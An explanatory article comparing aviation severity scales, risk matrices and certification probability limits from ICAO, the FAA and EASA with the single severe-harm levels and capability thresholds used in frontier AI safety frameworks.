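# Aviation severity categories and severe-harm definitions in frontier AI safety frameworks

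## What a severity category does in a risk assessment

A severity category is a named grade for how bad the outcome of a hazard would be. People who run dangerous systems combine that grade with an estimate of how often the outcome will happen to decide whether to go ahead, change something first, or stop. Aviation has a standard severity scale that runs from negligible to catastrophic. Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models have published safety policies that also depend on a level of harm, and some American states have written such a level into law. Several of these texts use the word "catastrophic" too, often for harm much greater than that of an air crash.

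Most of the vocabulary for comparing aviation severity categories with AI severe-harm definitions comes from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets out its safety management rules in Annex 19 to its founding convention. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) defines a hazard as "a condition or an object with the potential to cause or contribute to" an aircraft accident or incident. A safety risk is the predicted probability and severity of a hazard's consequences.

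### Gulls beside a runway

Gulls feeding beside a runway are a hazard. They can lead to a bird strike on take-off, which may dent the aircraft's nose. The strike may instead wreck an engine, so that the crew abandon the take-off late and passengers are badly hurt. Or both engines may fail just after lift-off and the aircraft may crash. Each of these is an outcome (ICAO mostly writes "consequence").

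Because people often confuse hazards with outcomes, ICAO's *Safety Management Manual (SMM)* (2018) includes an example to separate them. A fifteen-knot wind blowing straight down the runway helps an aircraft take off. The same wind blowing across the runway is a hazard because it can make the pilot lose sideways control. The aircraft can then run off the edge of the runway, which can lead to an accident. Where the hazard ends and its consequences begin depends partly on who is looking. According to ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2023), a longer guide to the same method, a pilot may see an engine shutdown in flight as a hazard, while someone else could call it a consequence.

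Severity is how much harm an outcome can reasonably be expected to cause. Likelihood is how often that outcome is expected to happen. Both ratings have to describe the same outcome, which is easy to get wrong. Dents may be fairly common at this airport and double engine failures very rare. An assessor who took the likelihood from the dents and the severity from the crash would give an alarming rating to an event that nobody expects, a crash that happens as often as a dent.

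ICAO does not fully settle which outcome an assessor should rate. Its manual defines severity by what one might "reasonably" expect, but ICAO also wants assessors to take account of the worst foreseeable situation. For the gulls, the first standard might point to the wrecked engine and the second to the crash. In its 2023 guidance, ICAO accepts that nobody can rate severity objectively when the worst possible consequence differs from the reasonably likely one. It is sensible to list the wrecked engine and the crash as two outcomes and rate both. This also fits the manual's instruction to identify all possible consequences and to separate loss of life from lesser ones.

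### The ICAO matrix

A risk matrix is a table that crosses severity categories with likelihood categories. ICAO's example has five letters for severity and five numbers for likelihood, and a separate table gives the verdict on each combination. Here the two are put together:

| Likelihood | A Catastrophic | B Hazardous | C Major | D Minor | E Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Frequent | 5A intolerable | 5B intolerable | 5C intolerable | 5D tolerable | 5E tolerable |
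| 4 Occasional | 4A intolerable | 4B intolerable | 4C tolerable | 4D tolerable | 4E tolerable |
| 3 Remote | 3A intolerable | 3B tolerable | 3C tolerable | 3D tolerable | 3E acceptable |
| 2 Improbable | 2A tolerable | 2B tolerable | 2C tolerable | 2D acceptable | 2E acceptable |
| 1 Extremely improbable | 1A tolerable | 1B acceptable | 1C acceptable | 1D acceptable | 1E acceptable |

In the cell 3B, the 3 means "remote", which describes an outcome that is unlikely but possible and has happened rarely. The B means "hazardous", the second-worst grade, which includes serious injury. So 3B might stand for a remote chance that passengers are seriously injured in an abandoned take-off. ICAO's example classes 3B as "tolerable", which means that the organisation can live with the risk because of its safeguards, though a manager may have to approve this. An "acceptable" risk requires no further action.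 If a risk is "intolerable", the organisation must reduce it immediately or stop the activity.

In a risk assessment, a severity category mainly determines how rare an outcome must be before its risk is tolerable or acceptable. In ICAO's matrix, a hazardous outcome (severity B) of remote likelihood is tolerable, but a catastrophic one (severity A) of the same likelihood is intolerable. Even when ICAO describes an event's likelihood as "almost inconceivable", a catastrophic outcome is only tolerable, while a hazardous one is acceptable and requires no further work.

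The likelihood words are less precise than they seem. "Improbable" means very unlikely and not known to have occurred, but the example table doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. If the airport goes by its own records, it might rate a fatal double engine failure improbable, which makes the risk 2A and tolerable. If it goes by the records of every airport in the world and finds even a few cases, "remote" fits better, and the risk becomes 3A, which is intolerable. Numbers help reduce this ambiguity. For example, one sample scale in the 2023 guidance counts occurrences at a single company, and its second-highest level centres on one occurrence a day, or about one flight in 1,100.

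All of these tables are illustrations that ICAO expects each organisation to adapt. They come from the manual's fourth edition. The 2025 amendment papers listed a fifth edition for the last quarter of that year, but IFATCA (2026), the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, reported a delay to the first half of 2026. ICAO's web page for the manual still presents the fourth edition.

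### From a cell to a decision

An acceptance criterion is a rule, set in advance, for when an organisation may take a risk. The table above gives a sample set of these rules, but a company can be stricter. ICAO describes a company that refuses 3B risks because of their severity and the financial or reputational damage an accident would cause. The same company accepts 3C risks for only a month or fifty flight hours, with extra precautions, and 3D risks only if its safety review board formally agrees.

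In the gull example, suppose the airport rates the wrecked engine and the injuries as occasional and hazardous, or 4B (an invented rating, not based on strike data). ICAO uses the same cell in its own worked example and classes it as intolerable. Following the manual's decision chart, the organisation then considers whether it can eliminate the risk. If it can't, it considers whether it can reduce the risk and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the remaining risk is not acceptable, the operation does not go ahead.

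The airport cannot get rid of the gulls, so it drains the wet grass that attracts them and sends out a patrol before departures. If these measures make the outcome remote, the rating falls to 3B. The manager then accepts or refuses the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the safeguards.

The severity letter has not changed. ICAO notes that reducing likelihood is easier and more common than reducing severity. The patrol, for example, keeps birds away from engines but does not help an engine that has already ingested one. In practice, the severity category often stays the same throughout the assessment while everybody works on lowering the likelihood number.

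A safeguard lowers the risk rating only once it is in place. If an airline plans to train its staff over six months, ICAO wants the original likelihood rating to remain until the last person has finished the course. The 2023 guidance also gives the example of an airline bringing aircraft back from storage after the COVID-19 pandemic. The airline had not followed the instructions for long-term storage because it did not know how long the aircraft would be stored. They were stored for more than six months, and many of the people who tracked their maintenance had been on furlough. The risk again starts at 4B. After the airline rehires competent staff, completes the overdue maintenance, flies the aircraft without passengers first and assigns experienced pilots, the risk falls to tolerable or even acceptable. ICAO acknowledges that no data support the ratings in this example.

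The rule should be fixed in advance because people may otherwise cheat or gradually depart from it. ICAO lists both of the following among the failings that assessors often report. Some users decide that they want a result in the green (acceptable) zone and then "cook" the definitions or the data until they get one. Others consider only a harmless consequence and leave out the ones that could realistically occur.

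Even when used honestly, the standard matrix can give odd results. It assigns the same colour to a frequent event with negligible consequences (5E) and a remote chance of serious injury (3B), though most managers would react to them quite differently. ICAO's guidance describes this weakness but labels 3B "not tolerable" in doing so, which contradicts its own table a few pages earlier. A busy safety manager could make the same mistake. These problems are a reason to treat the matrix as a way to sort risks, and to distrust anyone who quotes a cell as though it were a measurement.

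### What a severity scale is made of

Every severity scale needs a unit, usually deaths, injuries, money or physical damage. Many scales use several. A scale also needs cut-off points between grades and a top category, which normally has a lower limit but no upper one.

One sample scale in the 2023 guidance uses the same five grades to rate harm to people, property, budget, reputation and a few other things. The top grade covers multiple deaths, the loss of more than half of the organisation's assets, or a loss above 30 per cent of its annual budget. The next grade down covers a single death, several major injuries, or damage to less than half of the assets.

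This scale measures deaths in absolute numbers but money as a share of the organisation's budget, so the same ten-million-dollar loss could be graded at the top of the scale for a small charter company and near the bottom for a national airline. Placing multiple deaths in the same grade as a 30 per cent budget loss also sets a rough exchange rate between lives and money, intentionally or not.

The names of the grades mean very little without their cut-offs. On this scale the worst grade is "significant", and "negligible" is the second-lowest, though it is the lowest in the manual's matrix. Aviation's cut-offs can be precise. Under Annex 19 an injury is serious if, among other tests, it puts a person in hospital for more than 48 hours, starting within seven days of the injury. A broken bone also counts, unless it is a simple fracture of a finger, toe or nose. If the gulls wreck a single engine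 but cause no other damage and nobody is seriously hurt, ICAO does not class the event as an accident.

"Multiple deaths" sets a minimum but no maximum, and much of the comparison with AI depends on this. A crash that kills four people in an air taxi and one that kills four hundred in an airliner are both rated A, and if they are equally likely, they fall in the same cell of the risk matrix. This is tolerable in aviation partly because an aircraft has a fixed number of seats, which limits deaths on board, though not on the ground. If a harm had no such limit, the same category would have to cover a much wider range of death tolls.

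### Frontier AI frameworks

A frontier AI framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting the most serious risks of its most capable models. The idea comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The practice began voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53, which uses the name "frontier AI framework", now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one.

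In these frameworks, a developer usually names one level of harm, such as OpenAI's "severe harm" or Meta's "catastrophic outcome", instead of using a graded scale. It then describes abilities that would bring a model within reach of causing that harm. Nine of the twelve policies contain such descriptions, which METR calls capability thresholds. OpenAI has two for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it can give a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Each threshold has its own safeguards, which OpenAI requires before release for a High model and during development for a Critical one.

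This scale therefore grades the model rather than the harm. Microsoft's policy has four levels, from low to critical, which also describe how much help a model gives and to whom, without counting victims. This is roughly as if an airport considered only one outcome, the loss of an airliner, and graded each flock of birds by how much closer it brought that outcome. An airport could work that way, but it would have no separate severity category for a bad injury in an abandoned take-off.

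On ICAO's example scale, "catastrophic" covers a destroyed aircraft and multiple deaths, which could mean two. Some AI developers set their level of harm at thousands of deaths, so people in the two fields can use "catastrophic" for outcomes that differ a thousandfold. In aviation the word marks the worst of five grades, and a less severe outcome still gets a severity letter, a cell in the risk matrix and a rating of how tolerable the risk is. A framework with a single level of harm gives no rating to outcomes below that level, however likely they are. A disaster with two hundred deaths would be at the top of the aviation scale but could fall below the level at which an AI framework begins to apply.

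This can be reasonable in a framework written for the worst cases, since the company may have other policies for smaller harms. It becomes a problem if nothing else covers those harms.

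## How aviation defines its severity categories

ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) briefly describes each of the five severity categories, labelled A to E in ICAO's matrix. Each description mixes several kinds of harm. The table below separates these harms and shortens the wording, with a dash where ICAO mentions no harm of that kind.

| Category | Deaths and injuries | Damage | Safety margins and workload | Type of event |
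|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | Aircraft or equipment destroyed | – | – |
| B Hazardous | Serious injury | Major damage to equipment | Large loss of safety margin; staff in such distress or so overloaded that nobody can rely on them to do their tasks properly | – |
| C Major | Injury | – | Significant loss of safety margin; staff less able to cope with bad conditions | Serious incident |
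| D Minor | – | – | Nuisance; operating limitations; use of emergency procedures | Minor incident |
| E Negligible | – | – | – | "Few consequences" |

### Reading the ICAO table

The manual lists the entries in each row as separate bullet points, and ICAO does not explain whether an outcome has to match all of them or just one. One must be enough for the middle rows, since a passenger can break a leg without any damage to the aircraft. If the same reading applies to the top row, the destruction of an aircraft with nobody aboard is a catastrophic outcome. This case will arise more often from 26 November 2026, when ICAO's latest amendment to Annex 19 extends safety management systems to certified operators of remotely piloted aircraft on international flights. Such an operator could lose an aircraft at sea without hurting anyone and still have to rate the loss A, unless it had already adapted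 the table.

None of the five rows covers a single death. If a propeller kills a baggage handler, the assessor has to choose between category B, which seems too low because it stops at serious injury, and category A, which is for multiple deaths. The sample scale in ICAO's 2023 guidance puts a single death in the second-worst grade, and aircraft certification mostly does the same.

ICAO also tells assessors which harm to consider. Deaths and serious injuries count if the person was in the aircraft, came into direct contact with any part of it (including a part that had fallen off), or was exposed to its jet blast. Damage to the aircraft counts if it affects strength, performance or handling and would normally require a major repair. Damage to airport or air traffic control equipment counts if it makes it harder to keep aircraft apart or to land them. This last criterion helps clarify "equipment"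 in the top row. A baggage tractor destroyed by fire would not count, because losing it does not affect aircraft separation or landing.

The third edition of the manual, from 2013, has almost the same table. It lists "equipment destroyed" at the top, without mentioning aircraft, and uses "operators" for the people who might be overloaded. The 2018 edition uses "operational personnel", which is clearer because an operator in aviation is usually an airline.

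The more important change is in the text that introduces the table. In 2013 ICAO suggested that assessors ask how many lives might be lost, and it listed employees, passengers, bystanders and the general public. The corresponding passage in the 2018 edition replaces this question with the list of people inside the aircraft, in contact with it or in its jet blast. That list still covers a pedestrian killed by a falling engine panel, but it does not clearly cover someone who dies in a block of flats set alight by burning wreckage, if no part of the aircraft touched them. ICAO probably did not mean to exclude such people, since it still asks for all possible consequences, but an assessor who followed the list literally would leave them out.

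Even in 2013 the number of lives made little difference to the grade, since any outcome with multiple deaths was already an A.

The delayed fifth edition of the *Safety Management Manual* does not seem to have appeared. The May, June and August 2026 supplements to ICAO's *Products and Services Catalogue* (2026) list dozens of new and amended publications but not this manual, so the 2018 table is most likely still current.

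### Accidents and injuries under Annex 13

The severity table uses the terms "serious injury" and "serious incident" without defining them. Annex 13, the part of ICAO's founding convention that governs accident investigation, defines both terms, as does Annex 19.

For an aircraft with people aboard, an accident has to happen between the moment when anyone boards with the intention of flying and the moment when everyone who did so has left. At least one of these must also be true:

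- Somebody dies or suffers a serious injury from being in the aircraft, from direct contact with it or from its jet blast.
- The aircraft suffers damage that affects its strength, performance or handling and would normally need a major repair.
- The aircraft is missing, or nobody can reach it.

The 2018 manual's list of relevant harm follows the first two of these almost word for word, but leaves out Annex 13's exceptions. Annex 13 does not count injuries from natural causes (such as a passenger's heart attack), injuries that people inflict on themselves or each other, or injuries to stowaways hiding outside the areas for passengers and crew. It also excludes damage limited to, for example, a single engine, tyres, brakes, wing tips or small dents in the skin.

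ICAO classifies an injury as fatal if it leads to death within thirty days of the accident, a limit it uses to keep statistics uniform. If the person dies later than that, ICAO counts the injury as serious.

An injury is serious if it passes any one of six tests. Apart from the 48-hour hospital stay and the broken bone, they are:

- cuts that cause severe bleeding or damage a nerve, muscle or tendon
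- injury to an internal organ
- second- or third-degree burns, or any burns over more than 5 per cent of the body
- verified exposure to infectious substances or harmful radiation

These tests let investigators in different countries reach the same answer, but they put injuries as different as a cracked rib and a severed spine in the same "serious" category.

Annex 13 defines a serious incident as an incident whose circumstances indicate that an accident was highly probable, and notes that the two differ only in their result. For example, two airliners that miss each other by a few metres have had a serious incident.

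If an assessor simply looks up the defined terms in ICAO's severity table, a flight attendant's broken ankle rates as worse than a near-collision between two full airliners. An ankle broken in turbulence is a serious injury, which the table lists under B, while the near-collision is a serious incident, which it lists under the less severe C. The assessor can avoid this result by treating the near-collision as a large loss of safety margin, which is also in B, and by rating the collision itself as a separate outcome.

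The exception for injuries that people inflict on each other matters for the comparison with AI because frontier AI frameworks give a central place to deliberate misuse, such as a novice building a biological weapon with a model's help. Aviation deals with bombs and hijackings mainly through separate security rules.

### Certification grades for large aeroplanes

Airlines and airports use ICAO's categories to manage their operations, while a manufacturer seeking approval for a new airliner uses a different scale with similar names. In the United States, the rules for large aeroplanes are in Part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains one way to comply with section 25.1309, the general rule on aircraft systems, though manufacturers may propose others. The circular's definitions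 of major, hazardous and catastrophic carry more legal weight than the rest of it because they match the regulation's own definitions in section 25.4.

| Class | Aeroplane | Flight crew | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | No effect on what it can do | No extra workload | Possible inconvenience |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or function | Slightly more work, such as a routine change of flight plan | Some physical discomfort |
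| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or function | Discomfort, or significantly more work | Physical distress, possibly injuries |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin or function | Distress or overload that makes their work unreliable | Serious or fatal injuries to a relatively small number |
| Catastrophic | Usually lost | Multiple deaths, counting everyone | Multiple deaths, counting everyone |

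The FAA specifies that "multiple" means two or more, which largely settles how to classify a single death, a question ICAO's table leaves open. Because two deaths already make a case catastrophic, "a relatively small number" of fatal injuries in the hazardous class can only mean one. The hazardous class can still include several serious injuries.

The hazardous class covers deaths only among people "other than the flightcrew". If a fault killed the captain and the first officer landed safely, the case would fit neither the single-death nor the multiple-death wording. An engineer would presumably call it at least hazardous because of the strain on the surviving pilot.

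The FAA also treats a condition as catastrophic if it would prevent continued safe flight and landing, unless another FAA circular provides otherwise. This applies equally to a freighter with two pilots and a full passenger jet.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same five classes as the FAA, with similar wording, in the guidance that accompanies CS-25, its certification specifications for large aeroplanes. In the EASA version quoted by Bentley (2024), who writes for an aviation training company, a failure condition with no safety effect is one that would not, for example, limit the aeroplane's operational capability or add to the crew's workload. The FAA gives nearly the same example and adds that passengers or cabin crew may be inconvenienced. For hazardous conditions, EASA's guidance refers to injured "occupants" and the FAA's refers to injured "persons", which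 more clearly includes people outside the aircraft, such as a mechanic beside it.

### Failure conditions and events

The certification scale applies to failure conditions. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended. A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures or errors on the aeroplane, its occupants or other people, given the phase of flight, the weather and other circumstances at the time.

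Thrust reversers show why the difference matters. These devices direct an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. If a reverser fails to open on a long, dry runway, the pilots brake harder and the condition may be minor. If it opens unexpectedly at the gate while a mechanic is working beside it, it could kill one person, and the condition would be hazardous. If it opens in the climb and the pilots can no longer control the aircraft, the condition is catastrophic. A "reverser fault" therefore has no single severity, because the effect depends on what the reverser does and when.

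Many faults can also lead to the same condition. A cracked valve, a wiring fault and a software mistake might each open the reverser in flight. Some failures are latent, meaning nobody notices when they happen, so a valve could be broken for weeks before a second fault makes it dangerous. The regulator ties the permitted failure rate to the severity of the condition, so engineers need to know how likely the reverser is to open in flight from all causes combined. If they graded each part separately, they could find every part satisfactory and miss a dangerous combination.

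Another practical reason is that a new type of aircraft has no accidents or incidents to grade. But before it carries passengers, its designers can list what each system is supposed to do and work out what would happen if the system stopped doing it or did it at the wrong time.

The FAA defines an event more broadly, as any occurrence or condition that affects the aeroplane's safety. This includes external events such as gusts, ice, lightning and bird strikes, which engineers have to take into account but do not grade as failure conditions in their own right. The gulls beside the runway would enter a certification analysis as part of the circumstances in which something fails. The airport's safety manager cannot redesign the engine, so he or she starts with the gulls. The FAA excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts from its definition of external events, much as Annex 13 excludes injuries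 that people inflict on each other.

This analysis does not cover every dangerous feature of an aeroplane. The rule applies to a stall warning system, for example, while other requirements cover how the aeroplane itself behaves in a stall. Other requirements also cover engines that burst and throw out pieces of their rotors.

### Danger without injury

Both aviation scales give middle grades to outcomes in which nobody is hurt, because they count lost safety margin and higher crew workload. A safety margin is what separates the current situation from an accident. It can be height above a hill, fuel left in the tanks, a working backup system or a pilot's spare attention.

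Suppose an airliner that should land with thirty minutes of fuel in reserve lands safely with three. On a scale of deaths and injuries, this would get the lowest rating, the same as an uneventful flight. On ICAO's scale it is at least major, and an assessor could reasonably call it hazardous because almost the whole reserve was gone.

The grade also affects the decision. If an airline finds that its pilots are occasionally too overloaded to be relied on, the risk is rated 4B, even if the airline has never hurt anyone. This is the same intolerable rating as the engine wrecked by gulls.

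This suits aviation because crashes are too rare to learn from quickly enough, and pilots and controllers see losses of safety margin much more often. ICAO advises organisations to collect data on less serious events so that they can judge whether a hazard could lead to an accident.

The weakness of these definitions is that they rely on adjectives without figures. The FAA grades the loss of safety margin as slight, significant or large, and ICAO uses significant and large. Three minutes of fuel seems easy to classify, but two honest assessors could put twelve minutes in different categories. The workload test is more useful because an experienced pilot can say whether a crew could still be trusted to do the job accurately and completely, though that is still a judgement.

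### Three deaths and three hundred

Neither scale distinguishes among the most severe outcomes. The FAA uses three classes for losses of safety margin, from slight to large, but only one for all outcomes with two or more deaths.

This makes sense for certification. The usual catastrophic failure condition is the loss of the aeroplane, and the number of deaths depends mainly on how many people are on board. The same control failure would kill three people on a nearly empty flight and three hundred on a full one. An engineer who designs the control system has no influence over how full the flight is, and it would be strange to grade the fault as less severe when there are fewer passengers.

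A national regulator has thousands of incident reports to sort and too few people to investigate them all, so it matters whether an incident could have brought down an airliner or a two-seat trainer. The European Union has a scale for this purpose, the European Risk Classification Scheme, set out in Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034. National authorities apply it to the safety occurrences that airlines, airports and others report to them.

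The authority first identifies the most likely type of accident the occurrence could have become, such as a mid-air collision or a runway excursion. It then estimates how many people could have died, based on the size of the aircraft and how close it was to populated or high-risk areas. The regulation has five bands for the number of potential deaths: none, one, 2 to 19, 20 to 100, and more than 100. The accident type and the band together determine which of six letters the occurrence gets.

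| Letter | Accident that could have resulted |
|---|---|
| X | Extreme catastrophic accident, with a significant number of deaths possible |
| S | Significant accident, with deaths and injuries possible |
| M | Major accident, with a limited number of deaths, life-changing injuries or the aircraft destroyed |
| I | One death, a life-changing injury or substantial damage |
| E | Minor or serious injuries that are not life-changing, or minor damage |
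| A | No likelihood of an accident |

This scale's letters run in the opposite order to ICAO's. A is the most severe grade in ICAO's manual but the least severe here, which is unfortunate because the same people use both scales.

The European scheme addresses some complaints about the ICAO table. It has a separate grade for a single death. The severity estimate includes people on the ground, so an incident involving a freighter with two pilots can receive a high letter if it happens over a city. A near-collision between two airliners gets a higher letter than one between two four-seat club aircraft, even though nobody is hurt in either case. A digit from 0 to 9 then shows how close the occurrence came to becoming an accident, based on which safety barriers worked and which remained.

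The scheme is only a partial exception to the rule that aviation does not count deaths beyond the first few. Authorities use its score to decide which reports need attention, but it does not replace the categories that airlines use to decide whether to fly or those that manufacturers use to certify a design. It also has no further band above 100 potential deaths, so an accident that could kill 150 people and one that could kill 5,000 both fall in the top band.

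### Five invented events on the ICAO scale

The events below are invented. The ratings apply ICAO's wording to what happened and leave aside, for now, what else might have happened.

| Event | ICAO category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An oven in the galley stops working over the Atlantic and passengers eat cold pasta. | E Negligible | Few consequences |
| An airliner loses cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, follow the emergency checklist, descend and land early. Nobody is hurt. | D Minor | Use of emergency procedures |
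| Pilots about to land see a van on the runway and climb away, passing twenty metres above it. | C Major | Serious incident |
| Smoke fills the cockpit. The pilots can barely see their instruments and miss several checklist items, but they land safely. | B Hazardous | Crew no longer reliable |
| A small commuter aircraft flies into a hill and all three people aboard die. | A Catastrophic | Multiple deaths; aircraft destroyed |

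The oven and the hill are easy to classify. The pressure failure is D only if the assessor considers nothing beyond the words "emergency procedures". An emergency descent is hard work, and if it left the pilots significantly less able to deal with bad weather or a second fault, the event would belong in C. It would be difficult to defend as minor on the FAA's scale, because that class allows only a slight increase in workload, and the FAA's example is a routine change of flight plan.

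The van incident could be rated C, B or A. It is C as a serious incident, and B if twenty metres counts as a large loss of safety margin. It is A if the assessor rates the collision that nearly happened, as ICAO's request to consider the worst foreseeable situation suggests. The likelihood rating must then also be for the collision, not for a van being on the runway.

The crash into the hill would still be ICAO category A if the aircraft had been an airliner with three hundred people aboard. The European scheme puts the commuter crash in the band for 2 to 19 deaths and would put the airliner crash in the band for more than 100. If the aircraft that climbed away in the van incident was a large airliner, the European scheme could give that incident a higher severity letter than the crash that killed three people, because the letter depends on how many could have died.

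## How a severity category sets what aviation will accept

A severity category affects a decision only when someone has attached a limit to it. In aircraft certification, each class of failure condition has a maximum probability per hour of flight, and the manufacturer must show that the design stays below it. Airlines and airports use a risk matrix instead, which leaves managers some discretion over the cells in the middle.

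### Permitted probabilities in certification

The regulation for large aeroplanes sets its limits in words. A major failure condition must be "remote", a hazardous one "extremely remote" and a catastrophic one "extremely improbable". The FAA gives numbers for these words in its 2024 circular and describes them as harmonised with EASA's guidance. The last column below applies the numbers to an invented fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

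| Class | Permitted likelihood | Highest average probability per flight hour | Events in the fleet from one condition at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | No requirement | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Probable | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 a year |
| Major | Remote | 1 in 100,000 | 30 a year |
| Hazardous | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million | One in about 3 years |
| Catastrophic | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion | One in about 330 years |

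Each severity step above minor makes the limit a hundred times stricter. An engineer who moves a fault from major to catastrophic has to make it ten thousand times rarer, which may mean another sensor, a second computer or a new design. Manufacturers therefore have an interest in the lower classification. They do not have to calculate a probability for minor conditions, because the FAA assumes that ordinary industry practice is good enough.

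The verbal definitions mostly agree with the numbers. "Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the condition to occur during the combined working lives of all aeroplanes of that type. "Extremely remote" allows a few occurrences across the type. "Remote" allows several across a number of aeroplanes, but not one on each. This last definition fits poorly at the top of the remote range, where an airliner that flies 90,000 hours in thirty years would meet the condition 0.9 times on average, or almost once per aeroplane.

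The probability is an average over all the hours that aeroplanes of the type will fly. Engineers normally work out the chance of the condition on a typical flight and divide it by the length of that flight. This makes the target easier to meet for long-haul aircraft when the danger arises only once per flight. For example, a landing-gear fault might have a one in 200 million chance of causing a crash at each landing. That is one in a billion per hour if flights last five hours, which meets the target, but five in a billion if they last one hour, which does not.

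The FAA does not treat the limits as exact. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, a result up to three times the limit can still count as "on the order of" the target, and the FAA may allow more in a particular case because such small probabilities depend on so many assumptions. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a calculated probability below one in a billion does not make it extremely improbable.

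### How much evidence a category demands

The class also determines how much work the manufacturer must do to show that a system is safe enough. For a minor condition, engineers can usually review the design and installation to check that the fault stays isolated from other functions. For a major condition, a comparison with similar equipment that has a satisfactory service record may be enough. The FAA expects a very thorough assessment of hazardous and catastrophic conditions. This assessment normally combines engineering judgement with calculation, unless the system is simple and conventional or closely resembles an earlier one.

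Software does not wear out like a valve, so a failure rate is of little use for a programming mistake. Testing may not rule out mistakes either, since a complex system can have more possible states than anyone can list or try. Manufacturers instead use what the FAA calls development assurance, a planned series of checks for errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product. The severity class still determines how rigorous these checks should be, with worse potential effects requiring more rigor, although nobody has estimated the probability of a mistake.

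The FAA also exempts some cabin safety equipment, including emergency lighting, from the probability rule. Too many things can lead to an evacuation for anyone to say how likely each kind of evacuation is, so the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

### The single-failure rule

A catastrophic failure condition must have a low probability, and it must not result from a single failure. Both the European rule, in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, and the American rule require this. A manufacturer has to assume that any one part or connection will fail during any flight, however reliable it is. If the loss of one pin in the flight controls would bring the aeroplane down, the design is unacceptable even if the manufacturer proves that the pin fails once in a trillion hours.

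This rule protects against the common mistake of assuming that failures are independent. Suppose an aeroplane has two speed sensors, and each fails once in 100,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both sensors fail in the same hour is one in ten billion, well below the catastrophic limit. But if ice can block both sensors at once, the chance of losing both is at least the chance of that ice forming.

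The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. A fire, a fluid leak, the failure of a shared power supply or the same mechanic's mistake on both engines could each disable a system and its backup. The FAA allows an exception for failures so implausible that any knowledgeable and experienced person would rule them out, but manufacturers may not use probabilities to make that case.

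Hidden faults need further limits because a backup that failed last month is no backup. EASA applies three extra tests when two failures would together be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight:

- Adding another backup must be impractical.
- Once one fault is already present, the remaining chance of catastrophe must still be remote.
- The combined probability of the hidden faults must not exceed one in 1,000.

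For a part that fails once in 100,000 hours, the last test requires an inspection at least every 100 hours. The overall limit of one in a billion still applies. A design that barely passed the second and third tests would have a probability of about one in 100 million per hour (1/1,000 × 1/100,000), which is ten times the limit.

The absolute ban on single failures applies only to those that would cause a catastrophic condition. A single failure may cause a hazardous or major condition if it is rare enough. Classifying a condition just below catastrophic can therefore remove the need for a backup, as well as raise the permitted probability.

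### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to the 1960s and the certification of Concorde. According to the FAA, the British aviation authority started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours and roughly estimated that design faults in aircraft systems caused 10 per cent of these accidents. That gave one accident from such faults per ten million hours, and the authority thought Concorde should do better.

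At first the authority set no number for an individual catastrophic condition, since no single failure was supposed to cause one anyway. It set a limit only for all of them together. This proved awkward, because nobody could say whether the aeroplane met the limit until engineers had analysed every system and added up the results. The authority therefore assumed that an aeroplane has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

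| Step | Calculation | Result per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents from all causes | One per million hours | 10⁻⁶ |
| Share caused by aircraft systems | 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Limit for each of 100 conditions | 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 | 10⁻⁹ |

EASA states that the number of conditions was assumed "arbitrarily", and the older European guidance in *AMJ25.1309 Change15* uses the same word. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values since. American regulations lacked the full set of classes until August 2024, when the FAA published a new system safety rule that included "hazardous" (Federal Register, 2024).

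The total risk depends on how many catastrophic conditions an aeroplane has. If it had 300 instead of the assumed hundred, all at the limit, the total would be three times what the British authority intended. Even with a hundred, the invented fleet could have about nine catastrophic accidents in thirty years, although no one would expect any particular condition to occur. Real designs do better than this if most of their conditions are well below the limit, but the limit for a single condition does not guarantee that.

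The FAA now defends the numbers mainly on the grounds that fail-safe design, judgement and calculation together have worked acceptably in service. It does not regard the numbers as targets for the accident rate. The service record seems a better argument than the original one, because a regulator who had assumed fifty conditions, or two hundred, would have reached a different number by equally good reasoning.

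The calculation also counts accidents rather than deaths. It starts from a known accident rate, which is available only for a technology that has already had enough accidents to estimate one.

### The same category at a different rate

The same severity category can have different acceptable probabilities for different aircraft. The FAA's 2011 circular AC 23.1309-1E, which covers small aeroplanes certified under Part 23 of the regulations, uses the same names for failure conditions but divides the aeroplanes into four classes, each with its own limits. The table gives the highest acceptable probability per flight hour.

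| Typical aeroplane | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One piston engine, up to 6,000 pounds (2,700 kg) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| Several piston engines or a turbine, up to 6,000 pounds | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
| Over 6,000 pounds | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Commuter aeroplane | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |

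The FAA classifies a fault that would kill two people in a light single-engine aeroplane as catastrophic, as it would in an airliner, but allows the fault to be a thousand times more likely in the light aeroplane.

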